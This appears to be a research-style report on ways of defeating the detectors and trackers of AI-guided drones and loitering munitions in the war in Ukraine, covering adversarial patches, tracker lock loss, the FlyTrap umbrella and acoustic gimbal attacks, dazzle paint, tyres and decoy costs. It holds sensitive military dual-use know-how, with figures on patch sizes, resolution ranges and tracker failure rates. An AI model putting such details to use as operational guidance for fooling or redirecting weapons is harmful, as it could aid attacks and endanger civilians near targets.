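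### A test in which the patches partly worked

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* against YOLOv3, which they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put printed patches, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, on car roofs. In the side street, they also tried three long strips on the ground around a car, which left the car itself unchanged.

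Unlike RAND's team, they computed each pattern to lower the detector's objectness scores and scaled it to roughly the size it would have in the scene. They measured how far the average score dropped when the printed pattern was present. The table compares those drops with the results from patterns added digitally to photographs of the same two places.

| Scene and placement | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
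|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, ground strips | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The roof patches in the side street were almost as effective printed as they were on the computer. They worked on both moving and parked cars, in sun and shade. The ground strips were the best design on the computer but did much worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors, partial obstruction and changes of viewpoint disrupt the relation between a car and a pattern beside it, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

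The car park results are less convincing. The printed patch lowered the white car's score by 25% and the grey car's by 49%, no more than digital random noise had in the same scene. The blue car's score fell by 79%, but it was the only one of the three in the shade, and the detector had already scored it visibly lower before the patch went on. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from the pattern and how much from covering part of the roof. The side street results are stronger evidence for the pattern, because the printed patches there lowered scores by more than twice as much as digital noise did.

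A patch hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5, a fall of 80% leaves it at 0.18, which hides it, but a fall of 25% leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still reports it. These percentage falls are averages over many frames, and the patch can do better or worse in individual frames. In one published image from the car park, two cars with printed patches scored 0.32 and 0.40, although the average effect on two of the three cars there was much weaker.

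The test conditions also favoured the patterns. Du and colleagues computed them from hundreds of photographs of two places, then filmed the tests in those places from the same heights. Soldiers who park in a known spot might be able to do the same. But a supply truck on a long road passes changing backgrounds, and its crew cannot choose the height or direction from which a munition arrives.

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper also contains a table of results for printed patches, but the measurements come from Du and colleagues, so the two papers provide only one outdoor experiment. The table cites Du and colleagues' study, and all 11 values match. The totals of 2,126 and 5,225 frames also equal the sums of the counts that Du and colleagues gave for their footage with and without patches.

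### How much the pattern adds

Woo and Lee add a digital comparison, again using YOLOv3 and the side street, with a random pattern as a control for every placement. Without any patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2 out of 100.

| Placement | Precision, random pattern | Precision, computed pattern | Fall in score, random | Fall in score, computed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 29% | 73% |
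| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 21% | 86% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 | 16% | 67% |

A random patch on the roof lowered precision by 36 points, against 50 for the computed pattern, so covering the roof with almost anything explains much of the loss. The computed pattern has a larger advantage over the random patch on the objectness score, which it lowered by 73%, against 29%. The attack is designed to lower that score, so the score is a natural measure of the pattern's strength, but precision is closer to what matters to someone who wants the detector to miss the car.

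Three strips with random patterns halved the detector's precision even though they lay on the ground, so covering the car is not the whole explanation either. The detector had learned from ordinary pictures of cars, and a car framed by bright strips looks different from those.

Random noise may also be too weak a control. When Woo and Lee very heavily penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, the computed strips became nearly uniform in colour but still lowered the score by 47%, more than twice as much as the random strips did. Some of the effect attributed to an intricate pattern may therefore come from its colour. A printed patch should be compared with a plain one in a similar colour as well as with noise.

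How much the computed pattern matters varies with the target. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), pasted patches into real drone photographs and ran YOLOv5 on them, the family of detectors that the V2U reportedly uses. In the smaller model they tested, average precision for cars fell from 87 to 70 with random patches and to 27 with computed ones, so most of the loss came from the pattern. For trucks it fell from 46 to 14 with random patches and to 3 with computed ones, so random patches alone caused about three-quarters of the loss. If this holds outdoors, an army hiding trucks could get much of the benefit from an ordinary cover, without knowing anything about the detector. That would support RAND's argument about cheaper methods.

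Weather remains largely untested. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and snow while computing their patterns, as did Du and colleagues, and both teams concluded that it did not help. In all three of Woo and Lee's placements, however, patterns computed with simulated weather reduced precision more than those computed without it, although they lowered objectness scores less. Du and colleagues found no such advantage in precision. Their outdoor tests compared sun and shade but did not include real rain, fog or snow.

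### What the camera can resolve as a munition closes in

RAND's patches became less effective as the drone climbed. A munition descends towards its target, and the pinhole model, which can be used to measure range, can also show roughly when a pattern becomes readable. A camera with a 60-degree view and a frame 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, so an object's width in pixels is 1,660 times its real width divided by its distance. The table shows this width for a one-metre-wide patch facing the camera, the width after the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, and the time left before impact at two speeds.

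| Distance | Width in full frame | Width in shrunken frame | Time left at 100 km/h | Time left at 200 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 m | 3 pixels | 1 pixel | 18 s | 9 s |
| 300 m | 6 pixels | 2 pixels | 11 s | 5.4 s |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 6 pixels | 3.6 s | 1.8 s |
| 50 m | 33 pixels | 11 pixels | 1.8 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 m | 83 pixels | 28 pixels | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |

At 500 metres, the whole pattern is about three pixels wide in the camera's image, so its colours blend together. The seven-metre truck beneath it is 23 pixels long, which may be enough for a detector to find the truck. Both grow at the same rate in the image as the munition approaches, so a small patch always spans fewer pixels than the truck. The truck's outline is therefore already clear by the time the pattern's details appear.

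The viewing angle makes the problem worse for a patch that lies flat on a roof. From 500 metres away and 100 metres up, the patch appears a fifth as tall as it would facing the camera, so a one-metre square is about 3 pixels wide and less than 1 pixel tall. Patterns on the sides of a vehicle would be easier to see from there, but the munition may come from any side and then dive.

The two outdoor tests suggest roughly how close a camera might need to be for a patch to start having an effect. If RAND's camera had the 60-degree view assumed here, its 1.2-metre patches were about 66 pixels wide at 100 feet, where they had some effect, and 17 pixels wide at 400 feet, where they had none. On the same assumption, Du and colleagues' roof patches were about 49 pixels wide from the building and 33 from the drone. A one-metre patch is 33 pixels wide at 50 metres and 66 at 25 metres. A munition flying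 at 100 to 200 kilometres an hour covers those distances in roughly half a second to two seconds. The real cameras probably differed from the assumed one, and detectors differ too, so these figures give only an order of magnitude.

A printed pattern usually becomes readable too late to affect a weapon that chooses its target from far away. At the ranges Shumlianskyi estimates for the Hornet, a one-metre patch is at most 6 pixels wide when the weapon acquires its target. If an image-matching tracker is already following a truck, a pattern that becomes readable 50 metres away can't change the classification, because the weapon has already made it.

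A printed pattern could matter more against a weapon that keeps running its detector and steers by each new detection box. The detector might lose the truck in the last second or two, and a weapon that checks the target's class again before impact might break off its attack. But the munition is already flying towards the truck, and losing the box does not by itself turn it away. Its course then depends on how the tracker and guidance software handle a missing target.

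Some munitions might also resolve the pattern earlier. One that searches from low altitude, or comes over a hill close to its target, may first detect the target at short range. A zoom lens with a 10-degree field of view has a similar effect, making a one-metre patch about 22 pixels wide at 500 metres. But the camera then covers a strip only 87 metres across, so it is more likely to miss the truck.

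The most obvious way for the defender to make a pattern work from farther away is to enlarge it. A pattern running the full length of a seven-metre truck would be about 39 pixels long at 300 metres when seen from the side, within the range estimated for Du and colleagues' roof patches. It would need broad shapes, because fine detail would still blur together. Neither outdoor test covered a whole vehicle this way. Soldiers would also have to keep the pattern clean and in place on a truck that drives through mud.

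None of these experiments used the seeker of a fielded loitering munition (its camera and its detection and guidance software). Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, an older detector. Hartnett and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and explicitly excluded the smaller models designed for low-power computers, which are the most likely to fit on a cheap drone. Such a model might be easier to deceive, or it might lose the pattern sooner because it works on smaller images. An army that has captured a working V2U or Hornet could test this by filming printed patterns with the munition's camera, but it would have good reason to keep the results secret.

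## What can break the lock during the final approach

Once a munition has locked on to a truck, a pattern that fools the detector may come too late. The weapon now depends on its tracker, which can lose the truck for reasons unrelated to how the detector classifies it. The tracker only has to follow the truck briefly. In *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan cites a *Le Monde* report on the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, which a drone covers in seconds.

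Some drones that fly on after losing their link may have no tracker. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* examines two videos of supposedly automated attacks and argues that the videos show an autopilot holding its course, perhaps with some automatic guidance. A drone that only holds its course has no lock to break, but it will miss a truck that drives away.

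### How a tracker follows an object

A tracker that matches images keeps a picture of the truck, called the template. In each new frame it proposes several boxes near the truck's last position, scores them by how well they match the template and keeps the best one. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues) describes this as the usual method in drones that follow a chosen person.

Trackers limit the search in different ways. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tracker KCF searches only a region around the object's expected position. SiamRPN also lowers the scores of boxes that are far from the centre of that region or have suddenly changed size. SORT relies on predicted motion instead of appearance and picks the detector's box that best overlaps its prediction.

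The truck looks different as the drone approaches, so some trackers update the template. *SDG-Track* (2025), a system for small onboard computers, updates it only after the target's outline has stayed stable for 50 frames, or about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. The delay helps keep a passing branch or puff of smoke out of the template. But a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in that time. If it starts 300 metres away, the truck's image grows by 18%, so a strict version of this rule might never allow an update.

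### How the tracker loses its target

Smoke, trees and buildings can hide the truck, but a tracker can keep track of it through a short gap by predicting its motion. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a camera on a four-legged robot followed a tiny drone while a person walked between them. The person blocked the view for more than half a second 36 times, with the longest blockage lasting 2.78 seconds, and the camera found the drone again every time.

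But the two robots were working together, and the hidden drone drifted very little across the camera's view. A truck driver has good reason to brake or turn. In 2.78 seconds, a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 77 metres, and a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 39 metres.

*CosFly-VLA* (2026) explains that after a longer gap, the tracker may no longer have enough evidence to recognise the target, and the software has to estimate where it went. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) tested several methods on a small DJI drone. One stopped the drone when the target stayed hidden, which a fixed-wing munition cannot do. The paper's own method planned a path around the obstacle and found the target again, but a munition in a dive has little time for a detour.

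The tracker can also switch to a similar object. If two trucks of the same model pass each other, both may fall inside the search area and match the template about equally well. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that its tracker, which follows other drones, sometimes settled on the wrong object when several looked alike. A switch between trucks matters little to the attacker if both belong to a military convoy, but if the second truck is civilian, the strike could kill its driver.

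The stored appearance can also drift. Suppose the tracker's box sits slightly to one side and includes part of a hedge. The next update stores some of the hedge with the truck, so the hedge matches better in later frames. After several updates, the tracker may be following the hedge with a high score. Keeping the first template avoids this drift, but that picture contains almost none of the detail that appears later, when the truck becomes 25 times as long in the image between 500 and 20 metres.

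A gust of wind or a sharp steering correction can jerk the camera and break the lock. If the tracker searches an area twice as long as a seven-metre truck 300 metres away, a camera turn of about 1.3 degrees between two frames moves the truck's centre to the edge of that area. In Li and colleagues' simulations, strong, gusty wind made the SORT tracker lose its target in 75% of trials without any attack. They call switching to the wrong object in wind negligible, but the KCF tracker did this in 17.6% of the windy trials.

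Companies that build guidance systems acknowledge some of these limits, though they offer judgements rather than measured failure rates. *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a white paper by the thermal-camera maker FLIR, says "lock-and-fly" guidance can work at short range in controlled conditions, but warns of rapidly changing geometry and partly hidden targets. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian company PG Robotics, says in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the whole approach is at risk if the operator cannot get a good lock before handing over to the software.

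### What the weapon does after losing the lock

The software can respond to a lost lock only if it detects the loss. A tracker that has switched to another truck may still report a high confidence score. Li and colleagues found that scores were about the same before and after their attack, so a simple check on the score might not reveal the switch.

If the software detects that it has lost the lock, it can search again, continue to the target's last known position or abort. There is little public information about which option particular munitions use, although the choice largely determines who is in danger.

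A weapon that searches again may find its target, but it may also find something similar. A wider search covers more vehicles, including civilian and friendly ones. The danger is greatest when the software accepts any object of the right class instead of looking for the particular truck the operator chose.

A munition that loses its lock and continues to the target's last known position works well against a parked truck, but if the truck is moving, it endangers anyone who has since arrived at that spot. If a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its lock 100 metres from a truck moving at 50, the truck will be about 50 metres farther along the road when the munition lands. Predicting the truck's motion reduces the miss if the driver keeps going, but not if the driver turns off.

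Aborting protects the people around the target if the munition has enough height and time to pull out of its dive, but the munition still carries a live warhead and has to come down somewhere. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports a similar problem that doesn't involve visual locks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russian drones knocked off target over the capital now strike wherever they happen to be. This endangers people far from the intended target.

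An operator who still has video can select the target again. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming. According to the article, sharp manoeuvres or steep descents can also cut the Hornet's satellite connection. The operator is therefore most likely to lose contact during the dive, when the tracker may need correcting.

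### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Xie and colleagues presented FlyTrap, an attack on drones that follow a person at a set distance, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. Most such drones judge distance by the size of the tracker's box, flying forward when it shrinks and backward when it grows.

In the attack, the person opens an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker's box shrinks onto part of the pattern, so the drone reacts as if the person were walking away. It flies closer until the box is back to its original size. The pinhole model gives the distance at which it stops:

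final distance = starting distance × (real length of the boxed part of the umbrella ÷ real length of the person)

If the box covers 0.9 metres of umbrella instead of a 1.8-metre person, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6.

The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' tracking software. They used 9 metres as the range of a net gun and 6 metres as the range of a known attack on drone cameras. They counted an approach to within half a metre as a crash.

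| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 8 of 10 |

Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones. The researchers had computed its pattern on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, and the result looked roughly like a standing person. The other patterned umbrellas failed, so merely hiding behind an umbrella probably did not cause the effect.

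The paper also reports 100% success, down to half a metre, with full access to the tracker. In those tests, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The result supports the geometry but is weak evidence of how a drone would behave in flight. The patterns that worked best in these tests transferred poorly to other trackers. On recorded video, they averaged 4% on the researchers' measure of success, compared with 13% for the simpler designs.

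### Sound that shifts the camera

Li and colleagues disturbed the camera mount instead of changing the scene. Many drones hold their camera in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to sense movement and cancel it. Certain sounds can make the gyroscope register movement that isn't there. The gimbal then turns the camera to compensate, which shifts the picture and may put another object at the position the tracker predicted for its target.

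The team simulated this attack on two commercial gimbals and five trackers. The trackers switched to the wrong object in 75% of trials and lost both objects in another 18.6%. Trackers that compare appearances switched more often than those that rely on motion, especially when the two objects looked identical. Doubling the camera's speed to 60 frames a second weakened the attack because the picture moved less between frames.

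The researchers report 95.5% success in real-world tests, but this includes trials in which the tracker only lost its target. The tracker switched to the other person in 79.1% of trials. Of the 110 trials, 100 took place with the drone on a bench. In half of these, the team attached a vibrating device to the gimbal, and in the other half they used a speaker about 10 centimetres away.

Only ten trials involved a drone in flight. The drone hovered at about five metres with the device attached to its camera mount. Its built-in tracker switched targets six times and lost the target twice. The attackers also had to study an identical gimbal beforehand and follow the positions of the drone and both people during the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that other equipment could extend the range beyond 100 metres, but did not test this.

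### What carries over to a munition

Drawing a drone closer does little to stop a munition that is already flying at its target. In FlyTrap, the tracker's box stays on the umbrella, so a munition that steers towards the box would fly at the person holding the umbrella. If the weapon estimates range from the target's apparent size, the false box could make it overestimate the range, which might delay any action that the software times by distance. That delay would make no difference to a warhead that explodes on contact.

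Making the weapon switch to another object could save the original target, but the method in *Banshee* is poorly suited to the final approach. The SiamRPN tracker switched after disturbances of about one second, and the SORT tracker needed longer. A munition covers 28 metres in a second at 100 kilometres an hour and twice that at 200, so a loudspeaker on the ground would have to disturb the camera from tens of metres away, over the noise of wind and engine. A munition with a fixed camera has no gimbal to disturb. Anyone able to attach a device to the weapon before launch could sabotage it more simply.

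Smoke, trees and vehicles that resemble the target are more plausible threats to the lock because they require no special equipment or knowledge of the tracker. But the experiments with hidden and similar objects used small drones or recorded video, and they give no failure rate for a munition in a dive.

The consequences also depend on when the lock breaks. If it breaks 300 metres away, there are still several seconds for the truck to escape or the software to find something else. At 20 metres and 200 kilometres an hour, the truck's image grows by about 10% between frames, which may confuse a tracker that rejects sudden changes in size, but the weapon will probably land close to the truck anyway.

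In the simulations, SiamRPN also switched targets much less often when the two people were farther apart, because it searches only near the target's last position. With this kind of tracker, a misdirected strike is most likely to hit the object beside the original target, whether that is another military truck or a bus.

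## Paint, covers and decoys in the war in Ukraine

Soldiers and civilians in Ukraine have mostly tried changing how objects look so that they no longer resemble the images the detector learned from. This is simpler than computing a pattern because it requires no calculation or access to the model. They only have to guess what the training images looked like, which is easy when most of an army's trucks are dark green.

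The drawback is that a soldier who paints stripes on a truck doesn't know how much they lower the model's score, and they could even raise it. An attacker who computes a pattern can watch the score fall and stop when it is low enough. In Shrestha, Mahima and Perera's simulation, a plain grey square helped a model outline a truck. In another digital test, random patches made trucks much harder to detect, but those patches were noise, so the result may not apply to stripes.

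### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

Photographs of oddly painted Russian army trucks began to circulate in late May 2026. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces a 29 May post showing a KamAZ truck in black and white stripes. A second design, on a Ural truck, has swirling shapes that look like leaves. The War Zone's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* (2026) reports that both designs cover most of each truck's outside, including the wheels and tyres. It is unclear how many trucks Russia has painted.

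The claim that the stripes are a defence against AI comes from pro-Russian bloggers and outside analysts. One blogger called them "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting. The timing is consistent with that aim. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, relaying *The Telegraph*, reports that Ukrainian strikes between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the front quadrupled from February to May, and that Hornets were doing serious damage to Russian supply traffic there. The paint's purpose is therefore fairly well supported, even without an official Russian explanation, but its effect is much less certain.

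Two engineers told RFE/RL why the paint might work. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the detector's training data. De Cubber said that patterns missing from the drone's database would certainly affect the detector's performance. He added that developers keep military detectors narrow so that a model trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. A narrow detector is safer for civilians, but it may also fail to recognise an army truck in strange colours.

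Both men were reasoning from how such models work, and neither reported a test on the Hornet's software. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, states that experts "confirm" the stripes can mislead optical hunting systems, but the statements it relies on are predictions.

Distance could weaken the effect. If a stripe is 30 centimetres wide, the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples records it as about 1.7 pixels wide at 300 metres and 1 pixel at 500. After the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the stripe is about half a pixel wide or less, and black and white blend into grey. At the ranges where the Hornet is thought to acquire targets, its detector might therefore receive an image of a plain grey truck, which differs from a dark green truck much less than a striped one does. With a 10-degree zoom lens, the stripe would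 still be two to four pixels wide in the shrunken frame, so some of the pattern would survive.

The Ukrainian site Defense Express rejects the idea altogether. The British navy introduced dazzle paint in 1917 to make it harder for German submarines to judge a ship's course and speed. In UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* (2026), Defense Express explains that the paint worked against optical rangefinders, and only on large ships at long distances. It adds that dazzle didn't work on aircraft, and that machine vision works on a completely different principle. This is a good reason not to treat the ships as a precedent, but it doesn't show that stripes fail against a detector, because the argument from training images doesn't depend on how dazzle affected rangefinders.

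Defense Express's other, stronger objection is that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes at all. Libertad Digital likewise says that paint colour does not affect thermal sensors, which pick up heat from the engine and other machinery. RUSI (2026), a London think tank quoted in the same France 24 report, is more cautious. It says the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

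There are no known public figures for how often drones hit trucks before and after painting. The closest is a count by the monitoring group Tochnyi, which located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg. The paint appeared only at the end of that month, so the count could serve as a baseline. But a later count would not by itself show whether the paint worked, because drivers may also have changed their routes or hours.

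One month of strikes would also be weak evidence either way, because few of them would hit striped trucks. Suppose one truck in 20 has stripes. About six or seven of the month's 130 strikes would hit striped trucks if the paint did nothing, and about three if it halved the risk. But even with useless paint, chance would produce three or fewer about 11% of the time.

A controlled test would be more informative. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 recently tested modules that guide drones onto moving ground vehicles, and six of the seven makers passed, according to Головне в Україні's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). A similar test with green and striped trucks would provide the missing comparison if the module had to find each truck as well as follow it.

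### What a person sees

Ordinary military paint imitates the background, and the training images include many trucks painted this way. Soldiers who paint a truck to look unlike those images therefore usually give up its camouflage. Humphreys said that a person can easily see through the disguise. The truck still has a cab, wheels and a load bed, and it is still driving along a road. 24sata's *RATNE ZEBRE Ovako se Rusi brane od ukrajinskih dronova*, relaying The War Zone, adds that the striped trucks are far more conspicuous than standard ones and concludes that the paint helps only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a remote sensor.

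Whether striped paint is worth using depends on whether a person or software is searching. An operator who studies the video will probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. But if the operator is overseeing several drones and checks only where the software has drawn a box, a truck that the detector misses may get through however garish it is. If the weapon searches alone, only the detector's response matters. The paint is therefore more useful far behind the front, where fewer people can see the road.

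24sata suggests that the Russians are more concerned with the weapon's autonomous search than with its final approach. Once the weapon has locked on, the stripes could even help it, because a tracker that matches images may follow a high-contrast truck more easily than a green one beside a hedge.

Russia could avoid losing camouflage by painting its military trucks like civilian ones, which don't stand out but look different from the military vehicles in training images. This would shift some of the danger to civilian drivers on the same roads.

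### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any paint scheme to work only for a short time. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint, and the Russians could then change the paint, which would make more retraining necessary.

Noticing the problem is the first delay for the side with the drones. A detector gives no warning when it misses a truck, so developers have to learn about the paint from operators, reconnaissance footage or photographs online. People notice stripes easily, which shortens this delay. The developers must then collect and label images, retrain the model, check that it has not started reporting other vehicles by mistake, and load it onto their drones, including those in storage. A few photographs of real trucks would not supply thousands of varied views, but Dnevnik.hr's *Rusija pronašla neobičan način obrane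 od ukrajinskih dronova koji koriste umjetnu inteligenciju* notes that developers can also use simulations and combat data, and that updates can be very quick.

The materials are cheap, but painters have to treat every truck, while a developer can retrain one model and copy it to thousands of drones. Painters also get little feedback, because a striped truck that arrives safely may simply not have encountered a drone. Going back to an old design may not help either, since a retrained detector can still recognize earlier patterns.

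An example with invented numbers shows which side's speed matters more. Suppose that an army paints 10 trucks a day, that the paint works perfectly at first, and that retrained drones arrive 14 days after the first painted truck appears. The first trucks get 14 days of protection, those painted a week later get 7, and those painted after day 14 get none. While painting continues at a steady rate:

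total protection in truck-days = trucks painted per day × (days until retrained drones arrive)² ÷ 2

This gives 980 truck-days. Painting twice as fast doubles the total, but retraining twice as fast cuts it to a quarter. The army would do much better to hide its painted trucks until all were ready. Sending out 300 on the same day would gain 4,200 truck-days. In practice, photographs of the Russian trucks were online almost as soon as the paint attracted attention.

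The actual length of the cycle is unknown. A Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians continuously test new camouflage and the Ukrainians continuously adapt, but declined to give specifics. Brave1 also has a reason to sound confident. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may show the patterns already evolving, but it appeared within days of the zebra stripes, so it could just as well be another painter's idea as a response to retrained drones.

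Retraining the drones could put a striped truck in more danger than a green one. As 24sata points out, nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could be trained to look for the stripes and treat them as proof that a vehicle is hostile. The Russians could then exploit that by painting stripes on cheap dummies.

### Tyres on aircraft and outlines on the ground

Russia had tried another improvised disguise by August 2023, when satellite images showed used tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 air base, according to Libertad Digital. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on wings as an example of concealment from AI. With the tyres in place, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", RFE/RL reports.

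Moore's remark is better evidence than the blogger's caption about the trucks, because she worked on military AI and was describing how models respond, but she gave no figures. Libertad Digital goes well beyond her words when it claims that Central Command officials confirmed the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. She was talking about vision models in general and did not describe a missile that missed.

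The tyres may also work differently from the stripes. According to The War Zone, Russia used them to confuse long-range image-matching weapons. Such a weapon compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target, so the tyres only have to make the bomber look different from that picture. A new reference picture that includes the tyres might be enough to counter them, which would be simpler than retraining a detector. Russia could then move the tyres, which takes less work than repainting a truck.

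RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. The outlines are meant to cause false positives, unlike the tyres, which are meant to cause false negatives. RFE/RL does not specify that the outlines are meant to fool AI-guided missiles, and there is no known case of a weapon striking one.

A flat painting of an aircraft is most convincing from directly above, so it is better suited to fooling satellites or a steeply diving missile than a munition approaching at a shallow angle. From that angle, the painting looks squashed, while a real aircraft still shows the height of its body and tail. A real aircraft also casts a shadow and may give off heat.

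### Covers around gas tanks

After a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in July 2026, civilians in Zaporizhzhia began putting plastic covers at different angles around petrol stations' gas tanks to mislead AI cameras, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (2026).

Ukrainian investigators had access to the drone's code and its list of target classes, an unusual advantage over the soldiers painting trucks. Meduza's summary of a *New York Times* investigation (2026) gives propane tanks as an example of a target the drone may pick, and adds that some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A cover that breaks up the tank's rounded outline removes a shape the detector probably searches for.

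Yeniçağ does not report whether the covers have worked. If the recovered computers hold a readable copy of the detector, Ukrainian experts could run it on pictures of covered and uncovered tanks. The results would be far better evidence than anything public about the trucks. But even if the covers clearly fooled the detector, the drone would already be at the petrol station when it started to look for a tank, and if it couldn't find one, it might choose something else or crash nearby.

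### Dummy vehicles and what they cost

Unlike dazzle paint, a dummy has to look as much as possible like the training images. Low resolution helps, because at 500 metres a real seven-metre truck is only about 23 pixels long, and a crude plywood copy may look much the same.

Good dummies are also harder to counter through retraining than painted stripes. Developers can deal with stripes by adding striped trucks to the images labelled "truck". But they have to teach the model to tell dummies from real trucks that look nearly the same, and a mistake may make it reject real trucks. This is easier if the dummies come from one factory and share a visible flaw, such as the same seams.

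Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie*, relaying an investigation by *The Telegraph*, reports that Russia buys inflatable decoy tanks, aircraft and launchers from Chinese companies such as Gauss, while Ukraine uses inflatable and plywood decoys. The most advanced Chinese models are supposed to imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment. The claim that Gauss's products are combat-proven comes from the company's own advertising. Portal Obronny describes the products as a way to deceive human eyes, radar and thermal imaging, but does not report a test against an AI detector.

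Most of the available prices come from *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an essay by Maurin published in War on the Rocks in October 2026. Maurin served in a command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys.

| Item | Reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Cheap inflatable dummy | A few hundred dollars | Portal Obronny |
| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | War on the Rocks |
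| First-person-view drone, without its specific sensor or explosive | $400 | War on the Rocks |
| First-person-view drone with thermal camera, 2024 | About $2,500 | War on the Rocks |
| Hornet | About $4,600 | Vesti.bg |
| Hornet | $6,000 | RFE/RL |
| Javelin anti-tank missile, 2021 | $216,717 | War on the Rocks |

A $10,000 dummy easily pays for itself if it draws one Javelin. It would have to draw two or three Hornets, or more than four of the drones with thermal cameras, to cost the attacker more than the defender. A $100,000 dummy would have to draw 17 to 22 Hornets. A dummy that costs a few hundred dollars pays for itself with a single Hornet, but it is unclear whether that price includes any imitation of heat, without which the dummy may not fool a thermal camera.

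Maurin points out that a decoy's value depends on more than its price. An expensive dummy can be worthwhile if it keeps a munition away from a real vehicle or gives soldiers time to move, while a cheap one is wasted if nobody attacks it. Maurin estimates that a decoy meant to exhaust first-person-view drones should cost only a fraction of $400, and he knows of no documented use of electronic decoys at that price.

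Maurin argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, as well as at enemy commanders. In his own example, from January 2025, he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench that his unit was not sure it still held. Two Russian soldiers came out to check, which showed that the enemy held the trench. The call deceived people, and he says that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed. A decoy might fool a system that has not yet seen others like it, but he does not know how long that advantage would last and expects it to be short.

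He also suggests that a decoy could use up a classifier's capacity even if the system eventually rejects it. This makes more sense for a command post, where analysts review each report, than for a munition. An onboard detector processes every frame whether or not it contains a dummy, so rejecting one takes almost no extra computation. The munition loses time only if it has to fly closer to check, and at 100 kilometres an hour a two-kilometre detour takes 72 seconds.

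Maurin has a commercial interest in the value of decoys. Maksym Savanevskyi, who discussed dummy targets in an October 2026 interview with LB.ua, has the opposite interest because he is communications director of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 guidance module. Either company could support its case by publishing how often a working detector chooses a dummy over a real truck parked beside it.

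## How targeting errors can harm the side that launches the weapon

A munition that loses its target or picks the wrong one may cause an unintended engagement, a strike on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or the operators' own troops. Even a munition that harms nobody can help the enemy if it lands intact.

### Vehicles that both armies drive

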